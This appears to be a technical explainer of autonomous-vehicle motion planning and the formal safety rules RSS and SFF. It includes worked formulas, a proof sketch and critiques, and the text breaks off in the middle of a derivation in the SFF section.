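# Short-Horizon Safety Rules and the Safety of Driving Strategies in Autonomous Vehicles

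## How a self-driving car plans, and what a strategy is

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software makes the driving decisions. Two companies have published mathematical rules meant to keep those decisions safe. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. RSS defines safe distances between road users and how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. The chip maker NVIDIA followed in 2019 with the Safety Force Field (SFF). SFF calculates the region of space and time that each road user could occupy during an emergency manoeuvre, usually firm braking, and forbids control actions that make those regions overlap more.

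Both models evaluate a car's current action using the current positions and speeds of road users. The planning software, however, picks a course of action that takes several seconds to complete, and whether that course ends well depends partly on what other drivers do in the meantime. How far a rule about the present can make such a course safe is a hard question, and stating it precisely requires some terms from planner engineering.

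### From the route to the steering wheel

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual design as a stack of four layers. Perception, which sits beneath all four, turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into an estimate of where the car is and what surrounds it.

The top layer chooses a route. It treats the road network as a graph in which each stretch of road is an edge with a weight, and searches for the path to the destination with the lowest total weight. Such a graph can have millions of edges, but algorithms that preprocess it can find the best route across a continent in milliseconds.

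The behavioural layer takes the route as given and picks a manoeuvre, such as following the lane, changing lanes or turning right. At a stop line, it stops the car, tracks the other vehicles and pedestrians, and lets the car proceed when its turn comes. Most teams in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars in a mock city, built this layer as a finite state machine, a set of behaviours with conditions for switching between them. Because no sensor measures another driver's intentions, other designs use Markov decision processes, which weight the possible outcomes of each choice by their probability.

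A motion planner then turns the manoeuvre into a course that is physically possible for the car, comfortable for its passengers and clear of the obstacles the sensors have detected. An exact solution usually takes too much computation, so planners approximate. At the lowest level, a feedback controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes, and corrects the errors that build up between the planned and actual motion.

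Decisions at lower levels of planning cover less time. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives minutes or hours for route planning, seconds for turns, lane changes and stops, and hundreds of milliseconds for steering and pedals. Motion planners fall in between. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) say that motion planners usually look ahead around one second, though some look several seconds ahead.

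| Layer | What it decides | What it passes on | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Which roads to take | A sequence of waypoints | Minutes to hours |
| Behaviour | Which manoeuvre to carry out | A specification of the motion | Seconds |
| Motion planning | Where exactly to drive, and how fast | A path or trajectory | About one second to several |
| Control | How to correct errors | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Fractions of a second |

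Real systems are less tidy than the table. Paden and colleagues themselves call the partition "rather blurred", with variations across the literature.

### State, trajectory, strategy and horizon

The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the traffic at one moment. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) uses seven numbers for each road user: two for position, two for velocity, two for acceleration and one for heading. The joint state combines the lists for all the road users. A planner cannot account for anything its state leaves out.

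A *trajectory* is one fixed course of positions over time. *L5 Planning* (Gu, 2022), a set of lecture slides, defines it as a path parametrised by time. The path is the line along the road, and the trajectory adds when the car will be at each point on it. If two cars' paths cross, whether they collide depends only on the timing.

A *strategy* is a rule that says what the car will do at each later point, depending on what it has observed by then. Sarkar and colleagues write this as

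$$\pi_i(h_t) \in T_i(X_t).$$

Here $i$ is a road user, $X_t$ is the joint state at time $t$, $h_t$ is the history of the interaction up to $t$, and $T_i(X_t)$ is the set of trajectories physically possible for $i$. The rule $\pi_i$ maps the history to the next stretch of trajectory. Fisac and colleagues use a slightly narrower rule, in which the action depends on the current state but not on how the traffic reached it. Under either definition, one strategy can produce many trajectories, such as one if the oncoming driver brakes and another if the driver keeps going.

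Control engineers call this kind of plan *closed-loop*, and a fixed sequence of actions *open-loop*. The difference is smaller in practice, because a car that recomputes an open-loop plan several times a second also reacts to other people. But when choosing an open-loop plan, the planner compares courses of action as if later information could not change them. When choosing a closed-loop plan, it can rate a move more highly because the move leaves the car a good response to whatever the other driver does.

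The meaning of "strategy" varies, though. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, define a strategy as a manoeuvre and a trajectory that carries it out, with no conditional steps. Their model responds to events because it sets up a new game every second.

The *horizon* is how far ahead in time a plan or a check extends. Gu notes that a longer horizon helps a car avoid collisions but takes more computation. Plans that model other drivers need a great deal of it. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, computation grows with the product of the number of states, the number of actions available to each of two cars, and the number of time steps. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the joint state, so they model only one human driver. Planners therefore tend to use a receding horizon, which means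 they plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the beginning of the plan, then plan again from the new state. Sarkar and Czarnecki use a five-second horizon in their game, and Sarkar and colleagues use a four-second horizon with a decision every 1.3 seconds.

The planner has to estimate or ignore whatever happens past its horizon. Sarkar and colleagues estimate it by having each road user continue on the last chosen trajectory for another four seconds and adding the result to the score. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it assumes nobody changes course after the plan ends.

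### Three meanings of "strategic"

Traffic psychologists and standards bodies use "strategy" to mean the choice of route. The psychologist John Michon split driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort in 1985. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines levels 0 to 5 of automation, adopts his split. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to go and by which roads. Tactical effort covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational effort covers split-second corrections. The standard excludes strategic effort from the dynamic driving task, its term for the part of driving that an automated system takes over. The European project FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025) still makes the same exclusion, and *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*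 (2026) builds its system architecture on the SAE split. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) instead proposes sensorimotor, egocentric and social-cognitive levels.

Engineers who build planners often use "strategic" to describe the choice of manoeuvre. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the behavioural layer as the strategic level of autonomous driving. In the RSS paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua give changing lanes as their example of a strategic decision and overtaking a particular blue car as their example of a tactical one. Under the SAE definitions both would be tactical, so a reader who applied those definitions to the RSS paper would misread it. SAE International warns that the terms "strategic", "tactical" and "operational"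 may have different meanings in other contexts.

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this field, a strategic plan takes the other players' choices into account. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a driver who is about to pass a truck on a highway and sees another car coming up fast to squeeze through the same gap. The driver could brake early to give the other car room, or accelerate, which might close the gap soon enough to deter the other driver. Neither choice has a fixed outcome, because each changes what the other driver is likely to do.

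A planner that first predicts the other car's trajectory and then steers around it doesn't account for this, and can be overcautious or even unsafe. Assuming instead that the human will accommodate whatever the car does can make the car too aggressive. Fisac and colleagues try to avoid both errors with two planners. Their "strategic" planner solves a game between the two drivers over five seconds, in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how cars move. It passes a score for each possible situation to a "tactical" planner, which looks only half a second ahead but models the car's motion in detail. The tactical planner uses these scores to determine which situations are worth steering towards.

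From here on, "strategic" refers to the choice of manoeuvre and to plans that depend on others' actions. The two usually occur together in traffic, because a sensible decision to overtake or turn requires some expectation of how people nearby will respond. The term does not cover route choice, which is referred to as such.

### Working parts and sound decisions

A car can be unsafe because something in it breaks, or because it works as designed but makes a bad decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the absence of hardware and software faults *functional safety*, and sound decisions by a properly working system *nominal safety*. The car industry has long had a standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, which sets targets for hardware failure rates and prescribes how engineers should develop and test software. It doesn't cover the case where a car with flawless electronics pulls out in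 front of a lorry. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that no standard for nominal safety existed, and they proposed RSS to fill that gap. SFF and questions about driving strategies also concern nominal safety. When we judge a strategy, we assume that the brakes work and ask whether the car should have got into a situation where it needed them.

### The claim of 2021

Sarkar and colleagues argued that existing frameworks for nominal safety were missing strategic safety, which they considered necessary because unsafe behaviour at the strategic level can eventually lead to a hazard. They wrote that RSS and SFF concentrate on short-term reactive safety, for example over vehicles' instantaneous velocities, whereas a strategic planner produces a plan for a longer interaction.

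They make the claim in their paper's introduction, as a reason to classify strategies, and do not test it against either framework. It is also less obvious than it sounds, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered the long run from the start. They worried about "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads much later to an accident that is the car's own fault, and they built RSS around a proof by induction to rule these out. Nistér, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA are similarly ambitious. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (2019), they promise that a car using SFF does not contribute to an unsafe situation, and add that collisions would not occur if every road user could promise the same.

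Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, an NVIDIA engineering blog, describes SFF as an independent supervisor that checks the main planner's control commands for safety and overrides those that fail. Nothing in that description requires SFF to have access to the planner's intended course over the next ten seconds.

The dispute is therefore about whether a guarantee that holds at every instant is enough to make a strategy safe, and about what "safe" should cover. RSS and SFF may already provide most of what is needed if it covers only collisions for which the car would be to blame, but they may not if it also covers blocked junctions, standoffs and emergencies that the car forces on other people.

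### A left turn into a street that may be full

A single left turn raises most of these issues. Suppose a self-driving car, in a country that drives on the right, is waiting at a green light to turn left across oncoming traffic. It has no green arrow, so the oncoming cars have the right of way. The side street it is turning into may be backed up. If the car turns and the queue there does not move, it will have to stop with its rear still across the oncoming lane.

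Sarkar and Czarnecki count unprotected left turns like this one among the most critical tasks at an intersection with traffic lights. Human drivers also worry about getting stuck. Sarkar and colleagues describe a driver who starts a left turn without the right of way, then speeds up to avoid being stranded in the middle of the intersection.

The route layer has planned a left turn here, and the behavioural layer must decide whether to go or wait. "Start now and clear the junction in five seconds" is a trajectory. A strategy would be more like "Wait until the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough and a full car length is free in the side street, then go. If the oncoming driver speeds up before the car has entered the oncoming lane, stop before that lane."

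A planner can use that strategy only if its state includes the queue. In Sarkar and Czarnecki's games, the relevant vehicles are those on lanes that conflict with the turning car's lane, plus the vehicles directly ahead of those. Cars stopped in the exit street may meet neither condition.

The planning horizon also matters. In an invented but ordinary case, the nearest oncoming car is 90 metres away and holds a speed of 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, so it will reach the crossing point in 6.4 seconds. If the exit is free, the turn takes five seconds, which leaves 1.4 seconds to spare. Now suppose the exit is blocked, and the planner looks four seconds ahead, puts no value on what comes after, and makes a new plan every second. At the start it finds no collision, because the oncoming car will still be 34 metres short of the crossing point four seconds later. Three seconds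 into the turn, it makes the first plan that reaches far enough ahead to include the collision. By then the car is more than halfway through the manoeuvre, and the oncoming driver has 48 metres left to brake.

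## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In the blocked left turn, whether the two cars collide depends on how the oncoming driver brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the fact that every car in traffic depends on other drivers in this way. Their example is a car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If those cars close in, it cannot escape, and the only way to rule out being in that position is to keep the car parked. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and that it compensates for reasonable mistakes by other drivers, without promising that the car will never be in an accident.

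They wanted a proof of this because road testing takes too long. Human driving in the US leads to roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and they assume society will expect the rate for machines to be a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and changing a single line of the planning code would require repeating the test.

### Three aims and five rules

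RSS turns the duty of care in tort law into formulas. The duty requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others, and courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three aims for their version. It should be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with how people interpret the duty. It should be *useful*, meaning that it doesn't make the car drive so defensively that it blocks traffic. A rule that let a car change lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed would not be useful, because the car might never change lanes in busy traffic. And it should be *efficiently verifiable*, so that engineers can prove that a car follows it.

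Delayed accidents, the "butterfly effects" mentioned earlier, make verification difficult. Suppose a rule allowed any action that causes no collision within the next second. The rule would allow a car to travel at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 25 metres ahead, because the car would still be 5 metres short of the lorry a second later. But if the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. To check whether such a rule is safe, an engineer would have to follow every chain of actions and reactions into the future.

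Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided having to simulate the future by choosing definitions that allow a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that the car starts in an acceptable situation, and that following the rule from any acceptable situation leads to another one without a collision in between. The guarantee then holds for a drive of any length.

Five pieces of common sense lie behind the definitions:

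1. A driver must not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. A driver who moves into another lane must leave enough room for the people already in it.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Drivers must take extra care when something blocks their view.
5. Anyone who can prevent a crash must do so, unless that would cause a different one.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) summarizes how the formal rules work. Each rule pairs a condition with a proper response, which is a way of driving that avoids a collision, usually by braking. The condition refers only to current quantities such as positions and speeds, so software can check it instantly. If the condition holds now, starting the proper response now must lead to no collision. The condition therefore implies future safety, but only if the car carries out that response.

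### The safe following distance

The simplest case has two cars driving the same way in a single lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask how much room the rear car needs if everything goes badly. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a while to respond, and in that time it accelerates as hard as it can. It then brakes, but only at a moderate rate. The distance is safe if the cars still don't touch:

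$$d_{\min} = \max(0,\; D_r - D_f)$$

Here $D_r$ is the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and $D_f$ is the distance the front car covers:

$$D_r = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}$$

The rear and front cars start at speeds $v_r$ and $v_f$. During the response time $\rho$, the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ and reaches speed $u = v_r + \rho\, a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. It must then brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder, while the front car is assumed to brake no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

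Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | Distance covered at the current speed before the rear car responds | 10.0 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2$ | Extra distance from accelerating in that time | 0.4 m |
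| $u^2 / 2a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ | Distance to brake to a stop from the new speed, $u$ = 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
| $v_f^2 / 2a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ | Distance the front car covers while stopping (subtracted) | −25.0 m |
| $d_{\min}$ | Safe distance | 43.2 m |

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision. The rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so if their speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. Hasuo works through the four possible patterns of the two speeds and points out that the argument requires $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ to be smaller than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

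The result depends heavily on how hard the rear car expects the front car to brake:

| Assumed lead braking | Safe distance at 20 m/s | As a time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 28 m | 1.4 s |
| 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1.7 s |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 2.4 s |
| No limit | 68 m | 3.4 s |

The "two-second rule" for human drivers, which Mobileye cites on its page about RSS, gives 40 metres at this speed. With no limit on lead braking, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally that way. A low limit lets the car follow closely, but the proof fails if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the limit. The rear car cannot determine how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, because each value determines what drivers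 may assume about each other.

The rear car's own braking matters even more. If it committed to braking at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance would fall from 43 to 18 metres, but it would brake harshly whenever the rule applied. A quicker response also shortens the distance. With example values that Hasuo cites (a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², with the same braking rates), the distance is 34 metres.

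If two cars approach each other head-on in one lane, both have to stop, so RSS adds their stopping distances. The car on the wrong side must brake harder than the one in its proper lane. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², with the other values as before, they need to be at least 156 metres apart.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat pedestrians the same way, but with smaller numbers. They give a standing pedestrian a margin of 50 centimetres, based on a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². They state a margin of about 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, but the same formula and values seem to give only about 5 metres.

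### Sideways distance and the start of danger

RSS measures positions relative to the lane. Longitudinal position runs along it and lateral position across it, so a bend works like a straight road. Two cars have a safe lateral distance if they could both accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways until neither is moving across the lane, and still have a small margin $\mu$ between them. For a car on the left with lateral velocity $v_1$ and a car on the right with lateral velocity $v_2$, both counted as positive to the right, this gives

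$$d_{\min}^{\text{lat}} = \mu + \max(0,\; s_1 - s_2)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are how far each car moves to the right in that worst case (a negative number means to the left):

$$s_1 = \rho\,\frac{v_1+w_1}{2} + \frac{w_1^2}{2b}, \qquad s_2 = \rho\,\frac{v_2+w_2}{2} - \frac{w_2^2}{2b}$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the lateral velocities after the response time, and $b$ is the lateral braking. With illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for the response time, 0.2 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for lateral braking, two cars that are both keeping straight need a gap of $\mu$ plus 6 centimetres. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need $\mu$ plus 53 centimetres. Because no car holds a perfectly straight line, RSS ignores small wobbles when it measures lateral velocity.

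A *dangerous situation* exists only when the longitudinal and lateral distances between two cars are both unsafe at the same time. Driving side by side is therefore not dangerous in itself, even though the cars are too close longitudinally, and neither is being in a queue, where they are too close laterally. The *danger threshold* is the moment when the current continuous period of danger began.

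A car's required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the longitudinal distance, the rear car may choose any acceleration up to the limit during the response time, and must then brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. If the lateral distance became unsafe last, both cars must brake laterally after the response time, and once their lateral motion has stopped they may not move towards each other.

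RSS separates a reckless cut-in from a fair one by which distance becomes unsafe last. When a driver swerves into the lane 10 metres in front of another car, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe and the lateral distance becomes unsafe last, so the swerving driver, the only one moving sideways, must stop moving across. When a driver moves into the lane at a safe distance ahead and later slows down, the longitudinal distance becomes unsafe last, so the car behind must brake.

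### When another driver breaks the rules

Rule 5 gives a duty to a car that is the victim of a reckless cut-in, which has none under the earlier rules. If the other driver has not responded properly and the car has a legal *evasive manoeuvre* available, the car must carry it out. To test a manoeuvre, the software assumes that the other driver will keep the same acceleration or, if already braking, will brake to a stop. It then checks that the cars do not collide and are out of danger at the end. The manoeuvre is legal if it begins within the limits that the car must observe towards everybody else, so that avoiding one crash does not cause another.

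The evasive rule also reduces the harm from a wrong assumption about braking. Suppose a car follows at exactly 43.2 metres and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8. If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it will hit the stationary lead car at about 6 m/s. But because the lead car has exceeded the assumed limit, the evasive rule applies, and braking at 8 m/s² after the response time would stop the rear car with 24 metres to spare. However, an evasive manoeuvre may not always exist, and this part of RSS uses a simple prediction rather than the worst case.

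### Where routes cross

At a junction, cars on different routes have no shared "ahead" and "behind", and one route often has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the front car as the one closer to the area where the routes overlap, as long as neither has entered the other's route. They treat the longitudinal distance as safe if any of three conditions holds. When the distance becomes unsafe, the condition that held just before determines which cars must brake.

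| Why the distance was safe | Who must act when it no longer is |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could still stop before entering the other route | The car without priority brakes, and the other drives normally |
| The front car could brake hard, and the car behind could still stop in time | The car behind brakes, even if it has priority, and the front car drives normally |
| The two cars could not reach any shared point at the same time | Both brake, longitudinally and laterally |

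A car checks these grounds from the top down. Traffic lights fit the same scheme, since a green light only gives a route priority. The rule that "right of way is given, not taken" means that a driver with a green light must brake for a car that has got stuck in the junction facing a red light, if there is enough room.

The rule stops a self-driving car from insisting on its priority, and lets a car without priority pull out if the others can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this permission crucial in dense traffic, where a car that waited for a completely clear road might wait indefinitely.

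In the left-turn example, the oncoming car was 48 metres from the crossing point three seconds into the turn. With the braking values used above, a car travelling at 14 m/s needs at most 37 metres to stop, so the distance still counts as safe and the oncoming driver is responsible for braking. None of these definitions requires the turning car to wait until the side street has room for it.

### The proof by induction

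The proof that a car never hits the one ahead divides its drive into stretches that each end without danger.

The first stretch ends when the rear car sets off. A stationary car may not start moving in a dangerous situation, so there is no danger at that moment. From any later moment without danger, no collision can follow unless danger arises again, because the distance must become unsafe before the cars can touch. If danger does arise, the gap at that instant equals the safe distance, and the rear car begins its proper response. The safe distance is defined as exactly the room this response needs in the worst case, so the cars do not collide before either the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the distance is safe again, the stretch ends there. Otherwise, the rear car must wait until the danger is over, and the stretch ends when it sets off. Either way, the stretch ends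 without danger, and the same argument covers the next one.

The proof is short because the two definitions fit together so closely. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, had a computer check it for motion along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their version rests on an invariant, a condition that stays true as long as the cars follow the rule. With $x_r$ and $x_f$ as the positions of the rear and front cars, it is

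$$x_r \le x_f \quad\text{and}\quad x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} \le x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}.$$

Under this condition, the rear car is behind the front car and would also stop behind it if both braked now. The RSS safe distance meets this condition and adds room for one response time of the worst driving allowed. This extra room lets the rear car drive freely until the moment of danger.

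Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes. Two cars can collide only if both distances are unsafe, and the proper responses ensure that the cars either get out of danger or stop approaching each other in time. If all cars always respond properly, there are no collisions. They state that the induction still holds for crossing routes, but don't write out the steps. A further lemma covers road users hidden from one another. The final theorem is that no collisions can occur if every road user complies, a result they call "utopia".

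### What the proofs assume

The guarantee about the car ahead rests on these assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ and never moves backwards.
- The rear car responds within $\rho$, accelerates by no more than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ until then, and can brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ on the road surface it is on.
- $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is smaller than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.
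- No other vehicle moves into the gap.
- Nothing from outside the traffic intervenes. Hasuo's example is a comet that brings the front car to a sudden halt.

The theorem that nobody collides needs more:

- All road users respond properly at all times, human drivers and pedestrians included.
- Their parameter values agree, so that nobody brakes harder than the driver behind expects.
- Each car knows the layout of the road and who has priority. If it can't tell which route another car will take, it must respond properly for every possible route.
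- Each lane is a smooth curve made of straight pieces and arcs, and is no wider than half the radius of its bends.
- A car can end its sideways motion within the distance that the lateral formula allows.
- Hidden road users stay within the limits that RSS treats as reasonable.

Both results also assume that the car's sensors report positions and speeds correctly and that nothing in the car breaks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately. Hasuo adds a practical limit, since engineers have to write and prove a rule for each of a great many types of traffic scene.

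The theorem's strongest assumption is that everyone follows the rules, which is false on any road with human drivers. The theorem is still a useful check on the rules because it shows that everyone can follow them at the same time, but it cannot be used to predict how many crashes a car using RSS will have.

The guarantee is weaker for a single compliant car among ordinary drivers. The car will not hit a car ahead that stays within the assumed limits, but others may hit it. Mobileye says that a car following RSS will never cause an accident, which is partly true by definition. RSS holds a road user responsible for an accident if they did not respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible. Whether a court or the other driver would agree depends on whether the definitions are sound.

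### Why checking one pair at a time is enough

Under RSS, the car checks itself against each other road user separately, so it never has to consider all the traffic at once. Each check may produce an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car satisfies all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a "star-shape" calculation because the comparisons run outwards from one car.

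The number of checks therefore grows only in proportion to the number of road users, so five neighbours require five checks. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a planner that stored a value for every joint situation would need $10^{6k}$ entries for $k$ cars, or $10^{30}$ for five, even if it allowed only ten values for each of six quantities per car.

This works only because the definitions were chosen carefully so that the limits never contradict each other. For example, RSS never requires a car to speed up for a faster one approaching from behind. If it did, a car between a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to slow down and speed up at the same time. The software would then need to consider all three vehicles together, and the proof would no longer hold. At junctions, RSS avoids conflicts by defining each car's braking relative to that car's own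 route.

### The US regulator's pre-crash scenarios

The definitions are sound if they agree with human judgement, which a proof cannot show. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* tries to test that agreement. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had used crash data from 2004 to describe 37 typical pre-crash situations, which together represent 99.4 percent of light-vehicle crashes. Mobileye took the situations that involve more than one road user, worked out who would be responsible under RSS, and argued that a person would reach the same conclusion.

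| Scenarios | Who is responsible under RSS |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead accelerates, drives slowly, slows down or stops | The driver behind |
| A vehicle changes lanes, turns across or drifts into a vehicle going the same way | The driver who moved across at an unsafe distance |
| A vehicle overtakes or drifts into oncoming traffic | The driver on the wrong side, or both drivers if they had room to stop when the vehicle crossed over |
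| A vehicle runs a red light or stop sign, pulls out after stopping, or turns left across traffic | The driver with priority if that driver had room to stop, otherwise whoever failed to brake as required |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist on a straight road | Depends on the vehicle's speed and braking, and on when the driver could first see the person |

Mobileye left out vehicle failures, loss of control and crashes into stationary objects because RSS deals only with encounters between road users. The 99.4 percent is therefore the share of crashes that the regulator's list covers, not the share that RSS covers.

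The right-of-way verdicts are the hardest to accept. If someone runs a red light early enough for the driver with the green light to stop, and that driver does not, only the driver with the green light is responsible under RSS. Mobileye concedes that people would often give the other driver some of the blame. It replies that RSS will never clear a self-driving car that people would blame, because a self-driving car with priority always yields when it can. This reply does not cover a self-driving car that pulls out without priority in the same situation. RSS would clear that car, although by Mobileye's own account people would often give it some of the blame.

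The exercise is also fairly weak as evidence. Mobileye reasoned through sketches of each type of crash and relied on common sense to assign blame, without surveying drivers or comparing its judgments with court decisions. The exercise does show that the definitions give an answer in a wide range of familiar situations.

### Where Mobileye uses RSS

RSS is part of products on the road today. Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists RSS as a component of four systems. SuperVision, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road, has been on sale since 2021. By the end of 2025, Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 units to ZEEKR, Polestar and other car brands. The other three systems were not yet on the market: Surround ADAS, a cheaper system for highways; Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away; and Drive, which needs no driver. Mobileye's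 June 2026 blog post, *MaaS and Robotaxis at Scale*, calls RSS one of two key safety frameworks behind Drive. Both documents are Mobileye's accounts of its own products, and they don't show how many crashes RSS prevents.

RSS has also influenced technical standards. An industry alliance in China approved a standard in 2019 that takes its basic principles from RSS. Mobileye leads the working group behind IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that self-driving cars may make about other road users.

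Mobileye says its goal for driving decisions is zero failures. It believes that predicting human behaviour is too unwieldy to support that goal, so it relies on worst-case assumptions within set limits. In its annual report, it describes a strict separation between "comfort driving strategies and tactics" and "safety-related inhibitions and adjustments". The planner chooses the strategy, and RSS limits what the car may do at each moment while carrying it out.

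## The Safety Force Field

NVIDIA, like Mobileye, separates the planner from the safety check. It announced the Safety Force Field (SFF) in March 2019 as part of a planning and control layer for its DRIVE AV driving software (NVIDIA, 2019). RSS uses different formulas for cars that follow each other, meet head-on or cross paths. Nistér and colleagues wanted a single principle for all these cases. Their principle is that a road user must start an emergency stop, or do something at least as good, before it is too late.

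### Claimed sets in one dimension

For a car driving straight towards a wall, the *safety procedure* is to build up firm braking quickly and keep braking until the car stops. The car will not hit the wall if it starts this procedure before its stopping point reaches the wall. SFF sets only the last possible moment to start braking. A car that always waited until then would give its passengers a rough ride, so comfort is still left to the planner.

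The safety procedure sets the minimum braking, and the car may brake harder. Nistér and colleagues also set a maximum, which they expect to be the hardest braking physically possible. The *claimed set* contains every position the car could occupy at each future moment if its braking stays between these limits. Because the set covers time as well as space, two cars can claim the same piece of road at different times without conflict.

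Now suppose that two cars approach each other in one lane at 15 and 10 m/s, and that the safety procedure for both is to brake at 5 m/s². Their stopping distances add up to

$$\frac{15^2}{2\times 5} + \frac{10^2}{2\times 5} = 22.5 + 10 = 32.5 \text{ metres}.$$

SFF places no limit on either car while the gap between them is larger than 32.5 metres. At 32.5 metres, the claimed sets touch and both cars must act. If both brake, the slower car stops after two seconds and the faster one after three, nose to nose. If the faster car brakes a tenth of a second later, it stops 1.5 metres further on, in space that the slower car needs to stop.

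When one car follows another, only the rear car has to act. The lead car may brake at any rate up to the maximum. With the values used earlier for RSS (both cars at 20 m/s, the rear car braking at 4 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s²), the claimed sets touch at a gap of 25 metres. The RSS safe distance is 43 metres, and the difference is entirely due to the response time that RSS includes.

### The safety potential

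The *safety potential* is a number that measures how badly two claimed sets overlap. It is zero if they do not overlap and positive if they do. Nistér and colleagues allow several formulas. One adds together the two cars' times from the first overlap until each would have stopped.

If the two oncoming cars are only 30 metres apart when they start braking, they collide after two seconds, just as the slower car stops. The faster car is still moving at 5 m/s and would have needed another second to stop, so the potential is one second. Nistér and colleagues chose this measure partly because it correlates strongly with impact speed.

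The core rule of SFF is that every road user must improve the potential at least as much as its safety procedure would. To test a command, the software works out how the command would change the overlap and compares the result with the safety procedure. Nistér and colleagues call this *perturbation analysis*. Starting from the 30-metre gap, one second of driving has these effects:

| What the cars do for one second | Gap afterwards | Potential afterwards |
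|---|---|---|
| Both brake at 5 m/s² | 10 m | 1.0 s |
| The faster car keeps its speed, and the slower one brakes at 5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 3.2 s |
| Both brake at 7 m/s² | 12 m | 0 s |

Following the safety procedure leaves the potential unchanged, and braking harder than that removes the overlap. The faster car is not allowed to keep its speed, because doing so is worse than following its safety procedure.

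By the same test, a lead car need not brake for a car behind it. Braking, the safety procedure, would move the lead car's claimed set towards the follower. Carrying on is better than that, so SFF allows it.

### Why the potential cannot rise

Write the potential as $\varphi(x_A, x_B)$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the states of two cars, such as their positions, speeds and headings. By the chain rule, it changes over time at the rate

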